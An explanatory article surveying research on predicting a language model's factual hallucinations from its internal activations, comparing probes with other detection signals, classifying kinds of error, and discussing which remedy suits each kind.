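# Predicting a language model's hallucinations from its activations and choosing a remedy for each kind of error

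## What does it mean to detect a hallucination from inside a model?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Some of what it writes is false or has no support in any source, but is presented as fact in the same fluent tone as everything else. Researchers call these statements hallucinations. They are usually detected from outside the model, by checking the text against a reference work or a web search. Detection from inside uses the millions of intermediate numbers the model computes while it writes. A small classifier trained on those numbers can estimate how likely the answer is to be wrong. A more ambitious proposal would use the same numbers to predict what kind of error is coming, so that each kind gets its own remedy.

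The word "hallucination" has no settled meaning. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey that counted 31 ways of framing it, and applies the word to every error a model makes, including bias and failures of common sense. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) studies only "confabulations", wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Scores from studies that define the word so differently can't be compared directly.

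### Tokens, layers and activations

Software first cuts the input text into tokens, pieces of roughly three or four characters, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The two main operations are an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feedforward network, which transforms the result (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *What are Models Thinking about?*). At the end of the stack, the model converts the last vector into a probability for every possible next token. It picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and starts again.

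The vector at a given layer and token is called an activation, or hidden state. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) studies two models of about seven billion parameters, each with 32 layers and 4,096 units per layer. To write a fifty-token answer, such a model computes 1,600 of these vectors, which contain about 6.5 million numbers that the user never sees.

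Azaria and Mitchell argue that a model's activations should carry information about whether a sentence is true because this helps the model predict what comes next. Text that follows "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to call this an old misconception, whereas text that follows the true version is more likely to move on to other planets. The model can still write a false sentence, because it commits to one token at a time. Few true endings remain after "Pluto is the smallest", and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 wrongly completed the sentence with "dwarf planet in our solar system".

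### Building a probe

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts some property from activations. Orgad and colleagues followed a typical procedure. They asked the model questions with known answers, such as trivia, and let it answer in its own words. They labelled each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the reference, mostly with a simple text-matching rule, and dropped the cases where the model refused. For every remaining answer, they stored the activation vector from the same layer and token position. This produced a table with one row per answer, a few thousand columns of numbers and a final column for the label. Most of their ten datasets had 10,000 rows for training and 10,000 for testing.

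Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, does the rest. It computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the stored activation vector, w is a vector of weights of the same length, b is a single number, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The output p is the estimated probability that the answer is wrong. (Orgad and colleagues coded correct answers as 1, so their version gives the probability of being right; the arithmetic is the same.) To get p, multiply each entry of h by its weight, add everything up and add b. A total of 0 gives p = 0.5, a total of 2 gives 0.88, and a total of −2 gives 0.12. Training adjusts w and b until p comes out high for answers labelled wrong and low for answers labelled right. The language model itself does not change. On a 4,096-number activation the probe has 4,097 adjustable values, which is why it costs almost nothing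 to run.

The designer still has to choose which layer and token to read. Orgad and colleagues tried every layer and kept the one that did best on held-out data. The best tokens to read are usually those in the answer itself. The designer also has to choose a threshold, the value of p above which the system raises a warning. Training does not determine this value, which depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a false alarm, so a hospital and a quiz app will need different thresholds.

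The labels used to train and test probes deserve more suspicion than they usually get. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes that score every token as the model writes it, looking only for made-up names, dates, citations and the like. Free-flowing text has no answer key, so they had another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, look up each item on the web and label it. A human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. When the researchers planted 904 known errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling procedure caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the items left unchanged. A probe trained on such labels learns some of the labeller's mistakes, and the same kinds of mistakes affect its test scores.

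### Scoring a detector

A detector is any method that scores how likely an answer is to be a hallucination. Take an invented set of ten answers, four wrong and six right, sorted by the score a detector gave them:

| Answer | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| In fact | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | right | right |

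With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags answers A to E. It catches three of the four wrong answers, so its recall is 75%. It also flags two of the six right ones, a false-positive rate of 33%. At 0.3, it catches every wrong answer but flags half of the right ones. At 0.85, it flags no right answers but misses half of the wrong ones.

AUROC summarises the ranking without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random wrong answer above a random right one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The four wrong answers and six right ones form 24 pairs. Of the wrong answers, A and B each outrank all six right ones, D outranks five and G outranks three. The detector therefore ranks 20 of the 24 pairs correctly, which gives an AUROC of 0.83.

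A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many fabrications and raise many false alarms. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, Obeso and colleagues' linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87. At the threshold where it wrongly flagged 10% of correct items, it caught 65% of the fabricated ones. At those rates, in a long text with 100 correct names and dates and 20 fabricated ones, the probe would flag about 13 of the fabricated items and 10 of the correct ones, so more than four in ten of its warnings would be false alarms.

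### Signals that need no probe

The most obvious alternative to using activations is to use the probabilities the model assigns to its own tokens. If it gave low probability to the words it wrote, it may have been guessing. Perplexity, a common score based on these probabilities, measures how surprising the chosen tokens were on average. But the probabilities also depend on sentence length and word rarity, as Azaria and Mitchell point out, and on phrasing, as Farquhar and colleagues note. A model can spread its probability over "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" even when all its likely answers name the same city.

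Another method is to ask the model whether its answer is true. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed a model a question and an answer it had proposed, asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False, and measured the probability it assigned to "(A)", which they called P(True). Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) tended to be near 50% and so uninformative. Adding examples helped. On short-answer tasks, it also helped to show the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them.

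A third approach looks for agreement across samples. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced the measure that Farquhar and colleagues later developed, semantic entropy, which is the spread of a model's sampled answers over different meanings:

SE(x) = −Σ_c P(c|x) log P(c|x)

Here x is the question, c runs over groups of answers that mean the same thing, and P(c|x) is the probability that an answer falls into group c. Two answers belong to the same group if a second language model judges that each implies the other. If the token probabilities are unavailable, P(c|x) can be estimated by the share of samples in each group. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0 if ten samples all have the same meaning, 1.03 if they split into groups of five, three and two, and 2.30 if all ten differ in meaning.

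Semantic entropy can't detect errors that a model makes consistently. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times out of ten scores 0, the same as a model that is right every time. Farquhar and colleagues do not claim to catch errors that a model has learned consistently from bad data. A probe might catch them, because it learns from labels of right and wrong rather than from disagreement among the model's answers.

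Published results conflict on which signal works best. Farquhar and colleagues averaged across 30 combinations of model and task and got an AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy, 0.69 for a logistic-regression probe and 0.70 for P(True). Obeso and colleagues found that a linear probe did better on long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, with an AUROC of 0.87 against 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text. Training data probably explains part of the difference, since Farquhar's probe was trained on 400 examples per dataset and Obeso's on about 25,000 labelled responses.

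The broadest recent comparison is by Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, who ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets under one protocol. These are some of their AUROC values, averaged over the question-answering datasets:

| Signal | What it needs | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence the model states in words | text | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Whether other samples contradict the answer | text of several samples | 0.74 | 0.63 |
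| Semantic entropy | several samples and their probabilities | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Perplexity | token probabilities | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Model judges its own answer true or false | token probabilities | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Supervised probe (Azaria and Mitchell's design) | activations and labels | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Contrast-consistent search | activations, no labels | 0.56 | 0.58 |

Access to a model's activations helps when there are good labels and a good way to use them. The supervised probe leads on both models, though it had the advantage of training on questions from the same datasets as the test. Contrast-consistent search (bottom row), which also reads activations but looks for a truth direction without any labels, barely beats guessing. On the smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, the activation-based detectors as a group averaged slightly below those that use only probabilities (0.659 against 0.665).

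The probe's clearer advantage over sampling is that it needs less compute. Sampling means running the model several times per question, while a probe reuses activations that the model computes anyway.

### Who can read the activations

Detecting a hallucination from inside a model requires access to its activations. The model's developer has this access, as does anyone who runs a model with published weights. A customer who uses a closed model over the internet usually gets only text and perhaps some token probabilities. Orgad and colleagues name this as a limitation of their whole approach. Farquhar and colleagues could not test a probe on GPT-4 because users at the time had access to neither its probabilities nor its hidden states, so they counted samples instead. A partial workaround is to feed the finished text to a second, open model and read that model's activations, which requires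 an extra run.

### The early work

This line of research began with results from models much weaker than today's. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share of correct ones as the target. They trained an added output, P(IK) for "I know", together with the whole model, which requires more training than a probe. The largest version, with 52 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions. One of their examples is relevant to choosing a remedy. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the model gave a P(IK) of 18%, which rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

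Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network on a language model's activations without changing the language model itself. They wrote 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as cities and chemical elements, and always tested the network on a topic absent from its training. Half of the statements were true, and average accuracy was between 71% and 83% depending on the language model. Prompting a model to judge the statements did little better than chance. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found that flawed test sets inflate many published scores, but they report that Azaria and Mitchell's design still works on one collection of freely written answers where most rival methods score near chance.

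Orgad and colleagues then extended the tests to ten datasets and four models. On trivia answers from Mistral-7b-instruct, their best probe had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best score based on output probabilities. The gap was smaller on Llama-3-8b-instruct, at 0.83 compared with 0.79. They also trained probes to predict the type of error, and suggested that developers could tailor interventions to each type.

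### From a warning to a remedy

A warning is useful only if it leads to action, and four responses recur in the literature. Abstention means the model declines to answer or says it does not know. Retrieval means the system fetches outside documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. In a clinic, these documents can come from a pre-approved set of sources, as *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes. Resampling means generating several answers to the same question and selecting among them. Steering means adding a vector to the model's activations while it runs to change what it writes.

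A probe's weights w point from "right" towards "wrong", so one way to steer the model is to push its activations in the opposite direction. This might not correct errors, because a direction that predicts errors does not necessarily cause them. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the claim that a direction causes errors as stronger than the claim that it predicts them, and recommends comparing any steering vector with a random push of the same size. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that much of the steering literature has assumed the causal claim, and tests it on seven models. It is also hard to choose the strength of the push. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) cites several studies in which one fixed setting was too weak for some inputs and too strong for others.

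The proposal is to predict the kind of error first and then choose a remedy that suits it. The rodeo question shows why this is appealing. A model that lacks a fact can use a document, while sampling it thirty times will mostly produce guesses. A model that gives the right answer under a slightly different prompt may not need a document. Farquhar and colleagues, whose own method doesn't use probes, also argue that errors with different causes need to be handled separately. For the proposal to work, the kinds of error have to be distinct enough to need different remedies, and it must be possible to predict the kind from the activations early enough to act on it. The proposal also has to work better than the much simpler approach of responding to every warning in the same way.

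## In what different ways does a model give a wrong answer?

A single wrong answer does not show what kind of error the model made. When Orgad and colleagues asked Mistral-7b-instruct which town in southeast Wales became a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 2000, it usually answered Caerleon. The right answer is Blaenavon. The model may never have learned this, or it may have learned it and written something else. To tell these cases apart, researchers ask the question many times or in many wordings and look at how the answers change. Three labelling procedures use this approach, and they can give the same question conflicting labels.

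### Counting the answers

Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question at temperature 1. Temperature sets how much chance goes into the choice of each token. At temperature 0 the model always writes the likeliest token (greedy decoding), while at 1 it picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. The researchers settled on 30 samples because the share of questions with at least one right answer levelled off at around that number. They then sorted the questions by these cut-offs:

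| Type | Rule, out of 30 samples |
|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines at least 15 times |
| Consistently correct | The right answer appears at least 15 times |
| Consistently incorrect | The same wrong answer appears at least 15 times |
| Two competing answers | The right answer and a wrong one each appear at least 5 times, and their counts differ by 5 or less |
| Many answers | More than 10 different answers appear |

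The Welsh question is consistently incorrect, since the model answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon once. When asked who wrote the 2013 novel *The Kill List*, the same model gave 22 different names, which makes this a case of many answers. The actual author, Frederick Forsyth, came up once. Both types are subdivided by whether the right answer ever appears. The scheme covers 96% of Mistral-7b-instruct's errors on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions.

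The list of error types includes "consistently correct" because the procedure sorts questions rather than individual answers, and a model's greedy answer can be wrong even when most of its sampled answers are right. On the TriviaQA questions that Mistral-7b-instruct got right in most but not all samples, its greedy answer was wrong 12% of the time.

### Testing for knowledge, then for certainty

The second procedure first classifies errors by whether the model has the fact. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes missing-knowledge errors (HK−) from errors despite knowledge (HK+). *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) keeps this distinction and adds a second, based on how certain the model is.

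They first showed each model three solved examples and collected six answers to each question, one greedy and five sampled at temperature 0.5. They counted a fact as known if all six answers matched the reference and as missing if none did, and they dropped the remaining 3% to 5% of questions. Across the three models, which have seven to nine billion parameters, about two thirds of the TriviaQA facts counted as known and about 30% as missing. On Natural Questions, which consists of real Google queries, about a third counted as known and 60% to 64% as missing.

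The next step was to ask the known questions again under different prompts. Some prompts told the model to be truthful, some imitated a particular persona, and others were ordinary requests of the kind a user might write. One prompt, full of typos, told a story about a student called Bob who needs only half marks to pass. A wrong answer at this stage is an error despite knowledge. These errors occurred on 3% to 14% of the known questions, depending on the model, the dataset and the prompt. Even asking for accuracy could cause one. Llama-3.1-8B named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal under the plain prompt, but the Arctic fox after the instruction "Create responses that are truthful and meticulously accurate."

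By this test, errors made despite knowledge were about a tenth of Llama-3.1-8B's total on TriviaQA. The model had the answer to 15,829 questions but got about 5% of them wrong under the ordinary-request prompts, which makes roughly 825 errors. It lacked the answer to another 7,356 questions.

The last step measures certainty in three ways: by the probability of the answer's first token, by the gap between the two likeliest first tokens, and by semantic entropy. To divide high certainty from low, the researchers chose the threshold

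T* = argmin_t [ (number of wrong answers with certainty above t) + (number of right answers with certainty below t) ]

In words, T* is the cut that puts the fewest answers on the unexpected side, if one expects right answers to be certain and wrong ones uncertain. The researchers fitted it on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. With the natural mix, right answers would have dominated and pulled the threshold down, so that more errors counted as confident. Crossing certainty with knowledge gives four cells:

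| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| **Model has the fact** | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| **Model lacks the fact** | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

Certainty misalignment is, more plainly, a confident error despite knowledge. On average, such errors made up 9% to 43% of all errors despite knowledge. The range is wide partly because the three measures of certainty give different results. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, the share was 40% by first-token probability but 20% by semantic entropy. Chat training also matters. About a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of 0.5 or more, while about a fifth of the instruction-tuned version's errors had one of 0.9 or more.

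Noise in measuring confidence doesn't fully explain these confident errors, because some questions tend to produce them repeatedly. Simhi and colleagues compared the confident errors that different groups of realistic prompts produced. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, with confidence measured by first-token probability, the sets from two groups overlapped by 41% on average, against 14% for random sets of errors of the same size. Most of the confident errors still changed with the prompts.

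### Looking for a wording that works

The third procedure runs in the opposite direction. It starts from an error and searches for any condition under which the model gets the question right. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, define the conditions as combinations of a paraphrase, an instruction and a decoding setting such as temperature. None of these may add information about the answer. If the original prompt gets a wrong answer or an admission of uncertainty, the question receives one of three labels:

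- **Semantic illusion:** at least one condition gives the right answer.
- **Expressed uncertainty:** no condition gives the right answer, and in at least one the model says that it is unsure or does not know.
- **Confabulation:** every condition gives a wrong answer, with no expression of uncertainty.

Only semantic illusions and confabulations count as hallucinations in this scheme. The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When people are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, they readily answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's.

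The full test needs 600 responses per question, because it combines 30 paraphrases, four instructions and five decoding settings. But about ten paraphrases give nearly the same labels as all 30, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The decoding settings also have little effect on the labels. Llama 3.1 8B gave word-for-word the same response across settings only 34% of the time, but its labels agreed 85% of the time. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend ten paraphrases with greedy or low-temperature decoding.

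A paraphrase could also accidentally reveal the answer. To check, the researchers compared the probability of the right answer given the paraphrase with its probability given the original question. The differences centred near zero, both for questions the model answered correctly with at least one paraphrase and for those it answered correctly with none.

They ran the procedure on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, with filtered questions from TriviaQA and from SimpleQA, another set of short factual questions. The shares depend heavily on whether the instructions mention uncertainty:

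| Instructions tried | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three that ask only for the answer | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| The same three, plus one that invites "I don't know" | 64% | 4% | 32% |

Adding one sentence changed the label of most confabulations to expressed uncertainty. That label requires the model to admit ignorance in only one condition, even if it confidently asserts something false in all the others, so it doesn't mean that the model usually admits its ignorance on these questions.

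### One question, conflicting labels

Take an invented question: who designed the Aldern Bridge? Suppose the right answer is Calder, the model's favourite answer is Wray, and the three procedures produce these counts:

| Test | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 30 samples at temperature 1 | Wray 17, Calder 4, nine other names once each | Consistently incorrect, and also many answers |
| One greedy answer and five at temperature 0.5 | Wray 6 | Missing knowledge |
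| First-token probability, with the threshold at 0.5 | 0.57 for Wray | High certainty, so an uninformed guess |
| Ten paraphrases with greedy decoding | Wray 8, another name 1, Calder 1 | Semantic illusion |

These counts are correct. Lowering the temperature favours the most likely answers. If each name were a single token, lowering it from 1 to 0.5 would cut Calder's share from 13% to about 5%, and Calder could easily be absent from five samples. The six-answer test therefore indicates that the model lacks the fact, which is a reason to fetch a document. The paraphrase test indicates that the model has the fact, which is a reason to try another wording first.

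The procedures do agree at the extremes. If the model answers Wray under every wording and at every temperature, the error counts as consistently incorrect, as a missing-knowledge error, and as a confabulation in Kim and colleagues' sense. More generally, if the model never gets a question right in hundreds of conditions, it will rarely get it right even once in six tries. An error despite knowledge on the six-answer test is normally also a semantic illusion, if the plain prompt is among the conditions tried.

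The disagreement is about questions that the model gets right only occasionally, which seem to be common. For half of the semantic illusions, at most 13% of paraphrases worked on Llama and at most 17% on Gemma. At a success rate of 15%, six independent tries would all fail 38% of the time and all succeed about once in 90,000. A typical semantic illusion would therefore almost never count as known on the six-answer test. It would either count as missing or drop out of the data. This probably explains much of the gap between the 62% of errors that were recoverable on one test and the roughly 10% on the other, although the questions and models also differed.

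Counting answers groups errors differently from both of these tests. Orgad and colleagues keep the wording fixed, so a question that the model answers correctly until someone rephrases it will look consistently correct. "Consistently incorrect" and "many answers" describe how the errors are spread, and both include questions that the model can sometimes get right. Only the subtypes depend on whether the model knows the answer, and they use a lenient rule that one right answer in 30 is enough.

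### Two meanings of "confabulation"

Researchers use "confabulation" for different kinds of error. Farquhar and colleagues use it for answers that are wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes answered correctly and sometimes incorrectly under identical instructions. Kim and colleagues use the word for an error that persists under every condition tried, and they would call the sotorasib error a semantic illusion.

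| Pattern of answers | "Wrong and arbitrary" (2024) | "Wrong under every condition" (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong answer | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |
| Many wrong answers, never the right one | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| Sometimes wrong, sometimes right | Confabulation | Not a confabulation |

Kim and colleagues chose the later definition because they wanted a word for errors that come from missing or inaccessible knowledge, and in medicine, confabulation means filling a gap in memory with a false account, without intent to deceive. Semantic entropy, however, was designed to detect confabulations in the 2024 sense, and it misses the clearest case in the 2026 sense, a wrong answer that never changes. "Missing-knowledge error" and "error despite knowledge" are therefore safer terms, provided that a study also states how it tested for knowledge.

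### How far the labels can be trusted

All of these labels depend on how the researchers tested the model. In the 2024 paper, Simhi and colleagues also tried prompts that opened with three false answers, such as helium for the element with the symbol H. For Gemma-2-9B, this raised the rate of errors despite knowledge from 4% under the truthful prompts to 16% on TriviaQA, and from 8% to 24% on Natural Questions. A figure such as "3% to 14%" therefore depends on the prompts as much as on the model. The prompts also affect which questions the model gets wrong. When Simhi and colleagues compared two kinds of prompt on the same model, the overlap between the two sets of errors was between 0.29 and 0.47, where 1 would mean identical sets. Between different models, the overlap was only 0.09 to 0.16.

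The paraphrase test has a similar weakness, but the direction of its bias is known. Trying more conditions can change an error's label from confabulation to semantic illusion but never the reverse, because a right answer under one condition still counts after others are tried. Kim and colleagues therefore treat their confabulation rate as an upper bound on how often the model cannot reach the right answer.

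The types in the 30-sample scheme also overlap, by design. Orgad and colleagues illustrate "two competing answers" with the question of which letter appears in no US state's name, which the model answered with Q (correct) 15 times and X 15 times. This question also counts as both consistently correct and consistently incorrect under their cut-offs. Another of their examples, an arithmetic question, drew the right answer 14 times and at least 14 different wrong answers. It counts as "many answers", and one more right sample would have made it consistently correct as well. The overlap does little harm if the aim is to describe errors, but if each type is supposed to trigger its own remedy, someone has to decide which type takes priority.

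A deeper problem is that every scheme infers knowledge from behaviour. A model may contain a fact that no tested prompt brings out, as Simhi and colleagues acknowledge. They look for support in steering. It supplies no new facts, so it should help mainly where the model already has them, and it did help more on errors made despite knowledge. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a right answer may be a lucky guess. A model picking at random among five oceans has an 89% chance of naming the right one at least once in ten tries, which is enough to count as knowing the answer on the paraphrase test. It would get all six answers right on the six-answer test only about once in 16,000 attempts. Neither test is simply better, because the six-answer test is strict about what counts as knowing and the paraphrase test is strict about what counts as not knowing.

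Finally, the evidence is narrow. The prevalence figures come from short factual questions that the model answers from memory, and from open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems. Wrong answers from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-2 were about as certain as those from the 9-billion version, or slightly more so, but the larger version is still a small model. Simhi and colleagues say a main limitation of their work is that they provoked the errors they studied. Errors in ordinary use may have other triggers.

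### Errors outside the three schemes

Many errors don't fit any of these procedures. A summary can contradict the document it summarises, whatever the model knows about the subject. Of 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title that Kim and colleagues audited, 21% defined the word as this kind of unfaithfulness to a supplied source. The procedures also don't identify errors in reasoning. Orgad and colleagues sort arithmetic questions by their final answers, but the counts don't show which step went wrong. Questions with a false premise are also left out, including the Moses question that gave semantic illusions their name. The procedure only works for questions with one short, unambiguous answer, and the best reply to the Moses question is that he had no ark.

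## Can activations show which kind of error is coming?

The point in the text at which a probe works matters about as much as how well it works, because it determines which remedies are still possible. Before the model writes anything, a system can fetch a document, reword the question, steer the activations or decline to answer, and the user notices only a short delay. While the model is writing, the system can stop it mid-sentence. After the last token, the system can only check, retract or replace the text, which the user may already have read.

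### Where the signal is strongest

Orgad and colleagues trained separate probes at every layer and token position, from the end of the question to the last word of the answer. The signal is strong as soon as the question ends, fades while the model writes its opening words, peaks at the "exact answer tokens" and recovers a little at the end. Exact answer tokens are the ones that decide whether the answer is right, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". These are the AUROC values for two models on trivia and arithmetic:

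| Token the probe reads | Mistral-7b-instruct, TriviaQA | Llama-3-8b-instruct, TriviaQA | Mistral-7b-instruct, Math | Llama-3-8b-instruct, Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Last token of the answer | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.82 |

With the question alone, the probe for Mistral achieves about three quarters of its eventual advantage over guessing on trivia (0.26 out of 0.35), but only about half on arithmetic. That makes sense if a model usually either has a fact or lacks it, but can make a mistake partway through a calculation.

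A probe at the end of the question also cannot distinguish the right answers the model might sample from the wrong ones, however well the probe is trained, because the activations there are the same for all of them. If the model gets a question right half the time, the probe can predict that error rate but not which answers will be wrong. Reading the exact answer tokens avoids this problem, but Orgad and colleagues used a language model to find those tokens in the finished text. Their figure of 0.85 is therefore for detecting errors after the answer is finished, even though the activations come from the middle of it.

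### Forecasts from the question alone

*FACTCHECKMATE* (Alnuhait, Kirtane and colleagues, 2024) trained a small neural network to predict an error from the activations over the question. When the network predicts an error, the system steers the activations. The paper tested the network on 15 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On Natural Questions, it was right 70% to 79% of the time, compared with 73% to 83% for a version that also had access to the answer. Hiding the last three tokens of the question cut its accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 74.5% to 66.7%, as one would expect if the network uses the question's content.

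Their results on other datasets are harder to believe. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, accuracy from the question alone was between 80% and 97%, and for Gemma-7B the network did better without the answer than with it. On the GSM8K arithmetic problems, its accuracy for Llama-3-8B-Instruct stayed at 74.3% whether it was given the whole question or one missing one, two or three tokens. A classifier that gives nearly every question the same label would produce this pattern on an unbalanced test set. Alnuhait and colleagues balanced their training data, but all the models shared one test set, which is unlikely to be balanced for each of them, and they compare the network's accuracy with a coin flip's 50%. The Natural Questions figures seem safer to quote.

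*LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest test of early prediction. It covers 15 kinds of task, from question answering to translation, drawn from more than 700 datasets. A small network read Llama-2-7B's activations at the last token of the request and predicted whether the response would be a hallucination, in a wide sense that includes poor translations and summaries. The network was right 84% of the time on average, including 77% on translation and 96% on converting numbers. Asking the model whether it could answer accurately helped little because it nearly always answered yes. The prediction took 0.05 seconds, while writing a response of up to 50 tokens took 3.37 seconds.

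The 84% figure probably overstates somewhat how well the method works. Ji and colleagues labelled a response only when three automatic measures of text quality agreed. Middling responses, presumably the hardest to predict, got no label.

All such forecasts may partly reflect the wording of the questions, since anyone could see from the wording that some questions are riskier than others. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) trained a probe to predict how often a prompt leads to hallucination. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.78 with the true rates at layer 15, but the correlation was already 0.62 at layer 0, where the activation holds little more than a token's identity and position. A forecast based on wording can still help a system decide when to look something up, but it is weak evidence that the model's later layers detect a gap in its knowledge.

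### Flagging an invented name as the model writes it

Waiting until the end to check an answer is especially wasteful when the answer is long, since it may contain one false citation among fifty true statements. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe that avoids this wait by scoring each token. Its training data included long answers to requests for biographies, references, court cases and technical explanations, with the web-checked labels described earlier. Claude 4 Sonnet labeled each item as supported, not supported or lacking enough information, and the researchers counted the last two as hallucinations. A true but obscure detail could therefore be counted as a hallucination.

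These labels apply to whole phrases, which creates a difficulty for training. In "born in 2002", only the final digits may be wrong, so a probe that learns to flag every token in the phrase is learning partly from innocent words. Obeso and colleagues dealt with this by combining two penalties:

L = (1 − ω) Σ_i w_i · BCE(y_i, p_i) + ω Σ_s BCE(y_s, max_{i in s} p_i)

Here p_i is the probe's score for token i, y is the label (1 for a hallucination), and s is a labelled phrase. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is −log p when the label is 1 and −log(1 − p) when it is 0. The first sum penalises each token separately, with a weight w_i of 10 inside labelled phrases and 1 elsewhere. The second uses only the highest-scoring token in each phrase. Suppose the four tokens of "born in 2002" score 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, and the date is wrong. The phrase adds 5.9 to the first sum before weighting, mostly because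 "born" and "in" have low scores. It adds 0.1 to the second, because its highest score is 0.9. During training ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe learns from every token at first and later mainly from the highest-scoring token in each phrase.

On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. Adding LoRA adapters, which are small trainable matrices inserted into the model's layers, raised the probe's AUROC to 0.90 and its recall at a 10% false-positive rate from 65% to 72%. The adapters can change what the model writes, so Obeso and colleagues recommend a training penalty that keeps its output close to the original. The LoRA probe's advantage over simpler signals is much smaller on short trivia answers. With Llama-3.1-8B, uncertainty about the next token had an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.92 for the linear probe and 0.97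 for the LoRA probe.

The LoRA probe's AUROC of 0.90 is higher than the measured label noise would seem to allow. In a test with errors planted in Wikipedia passages, the labeller caught 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of unchanged items. If it made mistakes at the same rates here, and at random, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of at most about 0.82 against its labels, whatever the share of fabricated items. Either the labels are more accurate on a model's own inventions than on the altered passages, or the probe has learned to predict some of the labeller's mistakes. I would tentatively guess that both are partly true, but the published checks don't settle it.

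The method also detects only invented items, so it can miss a sentence that falsely connects two real people. When it flags a made-up citation, the flag does not show whether the model lacks the real one or could have produced it under another prompt.

### Which error types a probe can tell apart

To predict the type, Orgad and colleagues trained one probe for each pattern in their 30-sample scheme. Each probe had to separate one type of question from all the others on TriviaQA, using activations from the model's greedy answer. These are the AUROC values:

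| Type | Mistral-7b | Mistral-7b-instruct | Llama-3-8b | Llama-3-8b-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Consistently correct | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Many answers | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Two competing answers | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Consistently incorrect | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.64 |

Orgad and colleagues take the table as evidence that activations contain fine-grained information about errors, and note that even the lowest AUROCs are well above chance. For choosing a remedy, though, the low AUROCs matter most. If a probe's scores for questions inside and outside a type follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.89 means the probe would catch about 67% of the "many answers" questions while wrongly flagging 10% of the rest. At 0.64, the probe for consistently incorrect questions would catch about 22% at the same rate of false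 flags.

The two types of error that activations predict weakly need different remedies. When the model gives the wrong answer, Caerleon, 29 times out of 30, sampling again will mostly produce Caerleon, so the system needs to retrieve a document or abstain. When the right answer and a wrong one each come up 15 times, the right one is already among the samples and the system has to select it. A router that confuses these two cases will waste samples on the first and fetch unnecessary documents for the second. The "many answers" type is easier to predict from activations, but the system could identify it with a handful of samples anyway.

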